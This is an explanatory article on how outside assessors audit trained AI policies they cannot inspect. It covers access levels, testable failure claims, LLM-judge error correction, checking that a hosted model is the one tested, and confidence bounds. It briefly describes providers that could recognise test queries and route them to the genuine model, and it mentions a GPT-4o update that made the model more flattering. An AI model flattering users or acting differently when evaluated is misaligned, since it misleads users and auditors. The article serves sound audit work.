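# Checking a trained AI policy from outside, without access to its training internals

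## What an outside assessor is given and what is withheld

Regulators, auditors and customers often have to judge whether an AI system that somebody else trained is fit for use. The developer knows what data went into the system, what its training rewarded and which problems arose during training. Outside assessors usually know far less. They can use statistical tests, searches for failures, mathematical proofs and document reviews, but which of these methods are available depends mostly on what the developer hands over.

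Mobile networks have to keep adjusting the tilt of each antenna, the transmission power and the direction of the radio beams. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) expect trained controllers to take over these adjustments in 6G networks. In their account, the vendor protects its intellectual property by delivering the controller either as a program that outsiders cannot read or through a remote interface (an API). The operator sends in the state of the network and receives an action, but does not learn how the controller works inside or what its training rewarded.

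Operators often run equipment from several vendors and have to compare controllers whose internals they cannot inspect. Regulators also want the controllers checked, because telephone networks are critical infrastructure. GS and colleagues describe two possible problems. The vendor may have trained the controller on a stand-in objective that omits something the operator needs, or ignored a safety limit to make performance look better. Or the controller may have learned in an idealized simulator and then fail when sensors are noisy or equipment responds imperfectly.

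### Holding the policy or only querying it

A vendor that keeps its training record secret can still give the assessor the controller in readable form, or it can keep the controller on its own server and answer queries. The assessor can prove claims about the controller only with the readable file, and a toy version of the controller is enough to show why.

Suppose the controller has one input, the load $x$ on a radio cell, between 0 and 1. Its one output is the change in antenna tilt, in degrees, computed as $0.5\cdot\max(0,\,x-0.4)$. The operator requires that no single change exceed 1 degree. An assessor who has the formula can see that $x-0.4$ is never more than 0.6, so the output is never more than 0.3. This proves that the controller meets the requirement for every load between 0 and 1, including loads that are never tested. The proof doesn't depend on how the vendor arrived at 0.5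 and 0.4, so the assessor doesn't need the training record.

Now hide the formula. The operator queries the controller at loads of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and gets eleven answers, none above 0.3. But a different controller would give the same eleven answers. Add this term to the formula:

$$500\cdot\left[\max(0,\,x-0.72)-2\max(0,\,x-0.73)+\max(0,\,x-0.74)\right]$$

The term is zero everywhere except between 0.72 and 0.74, where it rises to 5 degrees. Querying at every hundredth would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the general point that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a hidden system without further assumptions.

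Such assumptions can be quite reasonable. If the operator draws its test loads at random from the mix of loads the network will meet in service, a long run without failures limits how often the controller can fail, though it does not show that the controller never fails. GS and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because they regard formal proof as unavailable for an opaque controller. They use statistical model checking, which runs a system many times and bounds its probability of failure.

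The unreadable program falls between the two situations. An operator who has it on its own machine can query it without limit and knows that the same controller answers every time, which a remote interface does not ensure. But unless somebody decompiles the program, the operator cannot write down the formula, and is no closer to a proof than with the interface. Readable weights make a proof possible but not easy, because real controllers have thousands of numbers where the toy has two, and large language models have billions.

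### The vocabulary of policies and access

A *policy* is a trained system that maps an observation to an action or an answer. The antenna controller is a policy, and so is a language model, where the observation is the text so far and the answer is the text that comes next. GS and colleagues write a policy as a function $\pi_\theta: S \to A$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions and $\theta$ is the set of numbers fixed by training. Their assessor can only submit a state $s_t$ and read the action $a_t$.

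An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a simulated hour of traffic or one conversation. Many requirements only make sense for whole episodes. For example, tilting an antenna by half a degree is harmless once, but doing it twenty times may leave a village without reception.

The numbers in $\theta$ are the *weights*. The policies that GS and colleagues tested are small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the connections between those two layers alone have 4,096 weights. *Activations* are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input. A *gradient* gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes with each input or each weight. An assessor who has the gradient of the tilt knows which way to push the load to increase the tilt, while an assessor without it has to try directions one after another. The *training record*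 consists of the data, code, objective, logs and checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training).

The names for levels of access come from software testing and computer security. Casper and colleagues applied them to AI audits and added the term "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the assessor gets | A question it can answer about the antenna controller |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (query) | Sends inputs and reads outputs | In what share of 10,000 simulated hours does coverage fall below the limit? |
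| Grey-box | Queries plus some internal signals, such as output probabilities | Did the safe tilt win by a wide margin, or only just? |
| White-box | Reads and runs the weights, activations and gradients | Can any load in the stated range produce a change above 1 degree? |
| Outside-the-box | Training record, documents, internal test results, staff | Did the training objective penalise gaps in coverage at all? |

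The last row is separate from white-box access, not a level above it. An assessor can have every weight but no training logs, or a full set of documents but no way to run the policy.

Grey-box access covers a wide range, and papers define it differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the assessor's own data as grey-box, and reserves "white-box" for cases where the assessor can also change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. It classes seeing a language model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, as black-box access. A list of what the assessor could do is therefore more useful in an audit report than the term "grey-box access" alone.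 Charnock and colleagues also treat information about the model and the time allowed separately, then combine everything into three summary levels, AL1 to AL3. Time can be the tightest constraint. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a week or less.

An assessor can also get most of the benefit of white-box access without being handed the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box* access, the assessor can run any analysis on the model while it stays on the developer's servers, but cannot copy its weights. In principle, the assessor could run a proof this way too. The assessor would then have to trust that the server ran the analysis on the policy that customers will get.

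Four terms for the work itself also differ in meaning. *Testing* runs the policy on chosen inputs and records what happens. *Formal verification* proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, as in the one-line argument about the toy controller. An *audit* is broader than either. Casper and colleagues describe it as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific criteria, so it may include tests, a proof, interviews with engineers and a reading of the training logs. *Certification* means issuing a statement, which other people will rely on, that a particular policy meets a particular requirement under stated conditions.

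An audit can end without a certificate, and any certificate it does produce may be based on little testing. GS and colleagues use "certificate" in a narrower technical sense, to mean a number computed from test runs, such as an upper limit on the failure probability. A network manager who hears that a controller "has a certificate" may well think it means something broader.

### Why developers withhold access, and why assessors want it

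Vendors most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding access, and the worry has a technical basis. According to Charnock and colleagues, an assessor who sees only a language model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. Access to activations and gradients makes the model even easier to reconstruct. An assessor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

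Theft of the weights is a separate danger, because whoever has them can strip out the safeguards and use the model for harm. The results of an assessment can be dangerous too, since a list of prompts that defeat a safety filter would help an attacker. Company staff also have to set up secure access and answer questions, and a long evaluation may delay a release. Privacy is a concern when the data are about people. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives the example of a lending system, where checking for discrimination may require personal data about loan applicants.

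Casper and colleagues respond to these reasons for limiting access by arguing that other industries solved similar problems long ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors read private accounts under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. AI developers could host assessors on site or keep the weights on their own servers. Their employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may pose a greater risk of leaks than any auditor. This is a good answer to the fear of theft but a weaker one to the concern about cost, since every one of these safeguards takes staff time.

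While lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about source code, because a trained policy's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, but that is not a reason to withhold the weights.

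Assessors want more access mainly so that they miss fewer problems, but it also protects developers from false alarms. Suppose a language model fails to answer a question about making a weapon. It may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have started every conversation with a hidden instruction to refuse. Queries alone may not show which explanation is right, but Charnock and colleagues point out that reading the instruction can. Access also lets an outsider check the developer's own safety claims, which gives customers and governments more reason to believe them.

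NTIA holds that the access an assessor needs depends on the question, and that inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system has discriminated unlawfully. Other questions need far more. One respondent to the agency argued that auditors must have everything a thief would have in order to judge what the thief could do with a stolen model. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that black-box access is too little for any rigorous audit.

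### From software testing to frontier models

Software testers had long distinguished between trying a program from outside and reading its code. Safety certification used a third approach. Aviation authorities, for instance, approve flight software largely on the developer's record of requirements, reviews and tests, which is outside-the-box access in the terms above. Academic AI research had little need for such distinctions. According to Casper and colleagues, for most of the field's history researchers evaluated models whose weights, data and methods were open to all.

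That changed when developers of the most capable systems, called "frontier" models, began withholding the details. As of early 2024, outside audits of these models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, relied only on queries and a few documents such as model cards (short published descriptions of a model). One respondent whom NTIA cites had proposed a closer arrangement, similar to one in banking, where the Federal Reserve Bank of New York embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

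The largest companies gave outside assessors considerably more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to much non-public information. But a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

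In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for a team from METR. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see.

Once outside assessors had access, the dispute shifted to what they could disclose. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

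METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Readers of the published report therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

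## Stating the claim and fixing which policy is tested

The assessor first has to replace "the policy is safe" with a claim that a test could contradict. Testing can't settle whether a policy "is safe", because two people can watch the same run and disagree about whether anything went wrong. For the antenna controller, the claim might be that this version leaves more than 1% of users without coverage in fewer than 5% of hours. The assessor would test this on hours drawn at random from last year's traffic and require 90% confidence in the result.

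### The parts of a testable claim

The table splits a claim of this kind into its parts. The middle column describes one of the tests GS and colleagues ran on a simulated car, and the right-hand column gives an invented example.

| Part of the claim | Simulated car | A bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One trained network, frozen after training | Model version, system prompt, tools and filters on a stated date |
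| Failure event | The car does not complete its task, or its safety costs exceed 100 in an episode | A named grader marks an answer as misstating a fee |
| Operating domain | A simulator with exact sensors and motors | Questions in English from existing customers |
| How inputs are drawn | A fresh random starting state for each episode | A random sample of last month's questions |
| Tolerated failure probability | 5% | 1% |
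| Confidence | 90% | 95% |
| Number of trials | 10,000 | 3,000 |

The two percentages are easy to confuse. A tolerated failure probability of 5% means that the policy may fail in up to one episode in twenty. The confidence describes the testing procedure, and at 90%, a policy whose true failure probability is above the limit will pass the test at most one time in ten.

The operating domain alone can determine the result. One of GS and colleagues' policies, which steers a simulated four-legged robot, failed in 0.8% of episodes when the sensors were exact and in 92% when they added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range. A correct certificate for exact sensors would therefore be of no use to a buyer whose sensors are noisy.

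Even within one domain, the measured failure rate depends on how the assessor draws the inputs. Suppose the antenna controller fails in 10% of busy hours and 0.1% of quiet ones, and three hours a day are busy. An assessor who draws hours evenly across the day will find a failure rate of about 1.3%. If the busy hours carry half the traffic and the assessor draws hours in proportion to traffic, the rate is about 5%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a vendor would prefer to quote the lower one.

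The assessor must settle all of this before the first trial. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing down the sampling rule and the number of trials in advance when testing robots that learn from human demonstrations. The paper's standard bounds require that no trial influences another and that conditions stay the same throughout, which may not hold if the sun sets during testing. The paper also warns against running trials until enough of them look good.

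A policy that fails one time in ten has about a 10% chance of getting through 22 trials without a failure. If the tester can discard any series with a failure and start again, up to five series in all, the chance of getting a clean series rises to about 40%. If the report mentions only the clean series, readers can't tell whether others were discarded.

### What counts as a failure

Of all these choices, the failure event is the one a vendor can exploit most easily. A robot that stops at once never hits anything, and a robot that ignores every hazard may always reach its goal. CORE-RL, GS and colleagues' procedure, therefore combines the two criteria. An episode $\tau$ fails if the policy does not complete the task or if its safety costs add up to more than a budget $d$, which the client sets:

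$$F(\tau)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \text{the task is not done}\quad\text{or}\quad \sum_t C(s_t,a_t) > d$$

Here $C(s_t,a_t)$ is the safety cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The Unified Reliability Metric is the share of episodes that do not fail.

GS and colleagues trained policies with PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that maximise reward, and with "Lagrangian" versions of both, which also penalise safety costs. They then treated the finished policies as black boxes. The table gives some results for the car and for the four-legged robot, which has to run without breaking a speed limit. A policy passes if the upper confidence bound on its combined failure probability, shown in the fifth column, is 5% or less.

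| Policy | Task not done | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Four-legged, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Four-legged, TRPO, 5% sensor noise | 93.6% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% | Fail |
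| Four-legged, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |

In the SafetyCar environment, the PPO policy completed its task in all 10,000 episodes but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of them. A buyer who checked only task completion would have seen a perfect score. The PPO-Lagrangian car would have passed a test of safety alone, although it didn't finish the task in a tenth of episodes. The four-legged TRPO robot broke the safety limit almost every time with exact sensors but never with noisy ones, probably because it could no longer run properly.

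The TRPO-Lagrangian car is a closer case. It passes on the task alone and on safety alone, but not on both together, because the two kinds of failure rarely overlapped. It failed the task in 164 episodes and broke the safety limit in 300, with only four in common, so 460 episodes failed in all. That failure rate is below 5%, but its upper bound is just above 5%. GS and colleagues had widened the bound so that the results for all nine noise settings would hold jointly with 90% confidence. For the noise-free setting alone, the same formula gives about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. Someone who chose between one setting and nine after seeing the data could therefore have decided whether the car passed.

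The safety budget matters just as much. GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with a cost limit of 25 but judged them against a budget of 100. The four-legged robot that passed averaged a cost of 29.7 per episode, and no episode cost more than 100. If only 5% of episodes had gone over 25, the average could not have exceeded 28.75. So more than 5% went over, and this policy would also have failed with a budget of 25.

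A weakness of the combined measure is that it counts an unfinished task as much as a broken safety limit. A client who can accept one unfinished delivery in ten but only one collision in ten thousand needs two claims, each with its own limit, and should require the policy to meet both.

### When a grader decides

A simulator can add up safety costs automatically, but deciding whether a language model's answer is a failure usually takes judgement. For thousands of answers, assessors often leave that judgement to another language model, called an LLM judge. They then measure how often the judge marks an answer as a failure, so the claim should state the judge's version and instructions.

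A grader can miss real failures and can raise false alarms. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of acceptable answers that it lets through. If the true failure probability is $\theta$, then the share of answers the grader flags, as set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

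The part $q_1\theta$ is real failures and the remainder is false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

A realistic example is the grader in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 96.8%). If a safety grader had the same sensitivity and specificity, a policy that never failed would appear to fail 3.2% of the time, and a policy that failed 1% of the time would appear to fail 4.0% of the time.

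The correction turns the 4.0% back into 1% only if the specificity is right. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. When the tolerated failure probability is 5%, that uncertainty matters far more than the sampling error in 10,000 tests. The usual error bars omit it because they are calculated as if the grader's labels were true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tries to correct this omission.

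Missed failures are worse for a safety claim, because they make the policy look better. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns. A grader that caught a fifth of failures and raised no false alarms would report a true failure rate of 5% as 1%.

In one batch the grader flagged nothing, and *Catching One in Five* concludes that a rate of zero like this puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the answers. If the assessor knew that the grader caught a fifth of exactly these failures, they could correct the upper bound by multiplying it by five. But a grader that cannot detect some kind of failure will flag none of those failures, however common they are.

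The correction also gets less reliable as the grader gets worse, because it divides by $q_0+q_1-1$. For the grader of scientific comments, this divisor is 0.84, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.2 points in the answer. If it were 0.2, the error would be five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing a grader's error rates from one model on another assumes that the grader errs equally often on both. That is doubtful when the newer model writes more convincing wrong answers. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the tested policy's own answers, including ones the grader passed.

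### Making sure it is the same policy

A test result applies only to the policy that was tested, and the operator may be using a different one. If the vendor delivers the policy as a file, the operator can easily check whether it is the same one. The assessor computes a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short string that changes if anybody alters a single bit, and prints it in the report. The operator computes the hash of the file it is about to install and compares the two.

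However, a hash covers only the weights file, and a hosted language model includes much more. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) also counts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the tools and retrieval system, the safety filters, the text-generation settings, the serving software, the hardware and the rules that route requests. Changing any of them can change how the service behaves. The developer could publish a hash for each component that is a file, but a customer who only sends queries cannot compute the hash of what is running on the server. Unless special hardware certifies that the published hashes match what is running, the customer has to trust the developer.

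Services sometimes change while keeping the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. Services can also change by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

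The usual precaution is *version pinning*, which means requesting a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of plain gpt-4o. This prevents the developer from moving the customer to a newer release without notice, but some parts of the system around the model can still change.

Ristea and Mavroudis checked this with a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, always with the same prompt and settings. They received between 37 and 163 different codes for each of the four dated names. An assessor therefore cannot use the code to establish that nothing has changed. The experiment does not show that the models behaved differently, because OpenAI has never fully documented what the code means and a change of hardware might alter it.

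### Comparing the answers of two interfaces

An assessor who cannot look inside the service can still compare its answers with those of a trusted copy, but requiring identical answers does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, with random sampling turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause the mismatches.

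*Model equality testing*, from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compares whole distributions of answers instead. The assessor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the reference copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, the assessor counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Write $\bar{k}$ for the average of this count over many pairs. The test statistic is

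$$\bar{k}_{\text{reference, reference}}+\bar{k}_{\text{service, service}}-2\,\bar{k}_{\text{reference, service}}$$

If both run the same model, mixed pairs agree as often as the others and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result can get by chance, the assessor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute it each time.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included hidden watermarks and *quantisation*, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had released, whereas false alarms alone would explain one or two.

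A service that passes may still be different, because the test misses nearly a quarter of typical alterations. It was weak at detecting a mild reduction to 16-bit numbers, and it caught swaps between some related Llama models only about three times in four. In harder cases tried by Cai and colleagues, the test detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did no better than chance when a quantised copy of a larger model supplied only a fifth of the answers. Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens is more sensitive, but the provider has to reveal those probabilities and the assessor needs the original weights.

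The trusted copy can also be the developer's own interface, so closed models can be tested too. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The method asks the model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. For each of the four models priced, asking five such questions 50 times each cost at most five cents and led to the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

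All the substitutions in that experiment replaced one model with another, so the figure is weak evidence about quantised copies. Changed settings, such as a different system prompt, can also trigger the method while the model stays the same, and the assessor cannot tell from the answers which of the two has changed. This is partly useful for a safety claim, since a new system prompt may invalidate the audit. But the method never detected some large changes of settings on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash.

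Substitution can have large effects on test results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Eleven of the 24 model interfaces tested failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety test run through a reseller could understate or overstate the official model's harmfulness.

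After the audit, the assessor needs to know when the service changes. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely output, since even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. They monitored 53 interfaces for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

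Checking every hour would cost about 50 cents a year per interface. However, the check compares the service's answers with its own earlier ones, so it will not detect a provider that was serving the wrong model from the start. It also does not show whether a change affects safety. Frequent checks bring back the problem of repeated attempts, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, will soon raise an alarm by chance. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a statistic that allows for continuous checking.

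All these comparisons work only if the provider treats the assessor's queries like anyone else's. A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Assessors can make this harder by varying their prompts and accounts and mixing their queries with ordinary traffic, but Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of test questions can defeat a provider that has tuned its service against that set.

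## Random testing and what a clean run shows

Suppose an assessor fixes the claim and the policy, then draws 300 test inputs at random and sees no failure. The policy may still fail sometimes. But if it failed often, 300 clean trials would be very unlikely, so the assessor can rule out the higher failure probabilities.

### How many clean trials a limit needs

Write $p$ for the failure probability. One trial goes well with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent trials all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. A policy with $p=5\%$ would get through 300 trials without a failure about once in five million attempts. With $p=1\%$ it would do so about one time in twenty, and with $p=0.1\%$ about three times in four. For 95% confidence, the assessor rules out every value of $p$ that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value that solves

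$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials an assessor needs.

| Limit on the failure probability | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
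| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while lowering the limit on the failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. Vincent and colleagues note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies with fewer than 50 runs. If all 50 runs succeed, the upper limit on the failure probability is still 5.8% at 95% confidence.

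A low upper limit on the failure rate matters most for policies that people use heavily. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day and has passed 10,000 random tests without a failure. Its 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to ten a day, the assessor needs about three million clean tests and a way to grade every answer. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 30,000 good answers, which people would then have to check.

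The assessor also has to define what counts as one use. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, each step fails with probability 0.1%, and one failed step ruins the task. The task then fails with probability $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. A per-step limit that looks strict may therefore be far too loose for the customer, who cares about whole tasks.

The share of bad policies among those that pass depends on what vendors submit as well as on the test. Suppose vendors submit 100 policies, of which ten never fail and 90 fail just over 1% of the time. With 299 trials each, all ten good policies pass, and so do four or five of the bad ones. Nearly a third of the policies that pass are then bad, even though the test worked as designed. So "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% chance that a policy that passed meets the limit, though people often read it that way.

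This reasoning underlies statistical model checking, the method GS and colleagues use. Ordinary model checking explores every state a system can reach, so it needs a description of the system's inner workings. Statistical model checking needs only a sample of complete runs and a rule that marks each one as a success or a failure.

### When some trials fail

A rule that allows no failures can reject good policies. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time has one-tenth the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Running more trials and allowing a few failures reduces the risk of rejecting such a policy.

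The *Clopper-Pearson bound* extends the calculation to this case. If the assessor sees $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With $k=0$, this is the earlier equation. If an assessor runs 773 trials and allows up to three failures, a policy at the 1% limit still has a 5% chance of passing, but the policy that fails 0.1% of the time now has about a 99% chance.

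GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes they would need to run to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time.

| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A few hundred episodes can show that a policy beats the limit if the margin is large, but a small margin takes thousands because it is hard to distinguish from luck.

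The "plus or minus" margin used in opinion polls doesn't work for a run with no failures. Its width depends on the observed failure rate, so with no failures the width is zero and the upper limit is 0%, even after only five trials. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is at or above the true failure rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, for every sample size and every true failure rate.

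This bound is slightly too cautious. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter one, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before the calculation. After 299 clean trials, a draw of 0.5 would lower the 95% limit from 1% to about 0.77%, and a draw above 0.95 would lower it to zero. Averaged over many uses, the method achieves its stated confidence level. But it is awkward for a certificate, because two assessors with identical results would publish different limits.

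### One car, nine settings

GS and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian car failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes. It met the 5% limit when the upper bound on its failure rate had to cover one noise setting, but not when the bound had to cover nine. For one setting, the bound is 4.88%, which is the failure probability $p$ at which 460 or fewer failures would happen 10% of the time.

For nine settings, GS and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error equally among the tests. Each setting gets a ninth of 10%, or 1.11%, and the limit rises to 5.10%.

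The correction is needed because testing at several settings raises the chance of a wrong pass. If a policy is just above the limit at all nine settings, and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^9$, or 61%. An assessor who publishes a list of the settings at which the policy passed therefore needs the correction. A buyer who named one setting beforehand, and will use the car only there, can rely on the uncorrected figure.

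Chance also affected whether the car passed. With a little noise in its actuators, the same car failed 444 times and passed, with a corrected limit of 4.93%. A difference of 16 failures between two batches of 10,000 is well within chance, so it isn't evidence that noise made the car safer. GS and colleagues ran the car without noise and with normal physics in two other batches, and it failed 459 and 481 times. With 481 failures, it would have missed the 5% limit even without the correction.

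Together the three batches contain 1,400 failures in 30,000 episodes. The upper confidence limit on the pooled failure rate is just under 5%, even at the stricter confidence used for nine settings. The car was probably good enough, but 10,000 episodes were too few to show it reliably. An assessor can't decide to pool the batches after seeing them, but could plan for 30,000 episodes when a policy is likely to be close to the allowed failure rate.

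The statistical bounds apply only to the nine tested points, although GS and colleagues present the settings that pass as a region in which the policy is safe to use. For example, the tests used noise levels of 5% and 10%, so the bounds don't cover 7%. The assessor has to argue separately that the failure rate changes smoothly between the tested levels.

### Bounding an average reward

Sometimes the client cares about a quantity and not only about success or failure, for example the average amount of traffic a network carries. GS and colleagues bound the average reward with *Hoeffding's inequality*. If the total reward of every possible episode lies between $a$ and $b$, and $N$ episodes have an average of $\bar{x}$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true average $\mu$ satisfies

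$$\mu\ \ge\ \bar{x}-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 episodes and the correction for nine settings, the square root is about 0.015, so the guaranteed average is the observed average minus 1.5% of the range.

One of the policies steers a simulated robot to a goal. With slight actuator noise, its average reward was 26.45, and Hoeffding's lower bound was −273.54. With heavier noise, the same policy failed in 48% of episodes and averaged 2.01, with a bound of −297.98. The bound is about 300 below the average in both cases, which implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000. That range seems unrealistically wide given these averages. The bounds are correct but almost useless, because a client who saw only them could hardly tell a policy that mostly works from one that fails about half the time.

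A narrower range would raise the lower bound. If the simulator's rules kept every episode's score between −10 and 40, the same data would give a lower bound of about 25.7. The assessor can't use the lowest and highest scores from the test as the range, because the inequality has to allow for disastrous episodes that never came up.

The method works better where the range is small compared with the average. GS and colleagues' safety costs have a range of about 1,000, so the car's average cost of 28.9 gives an upper bound of 43.9. The four-legged robot earned 2,881 on average, so subtracting 300 still leaves a useful figure.

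A policy can have bad episodes even when its average is tightly bounded. The car's average cost was far below the budget of 100, but 3% of its episodes went over. Vincent and colleagues therefore bound the whole distribution of rewards, starting from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With 10,000 episodes and 90% confidence, the true share of episodes below any given reward is at most 1.1 percentage points above the observed share. This holds for all reward levels at once, whatever the range of possible rewards.

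### Testing until something passes

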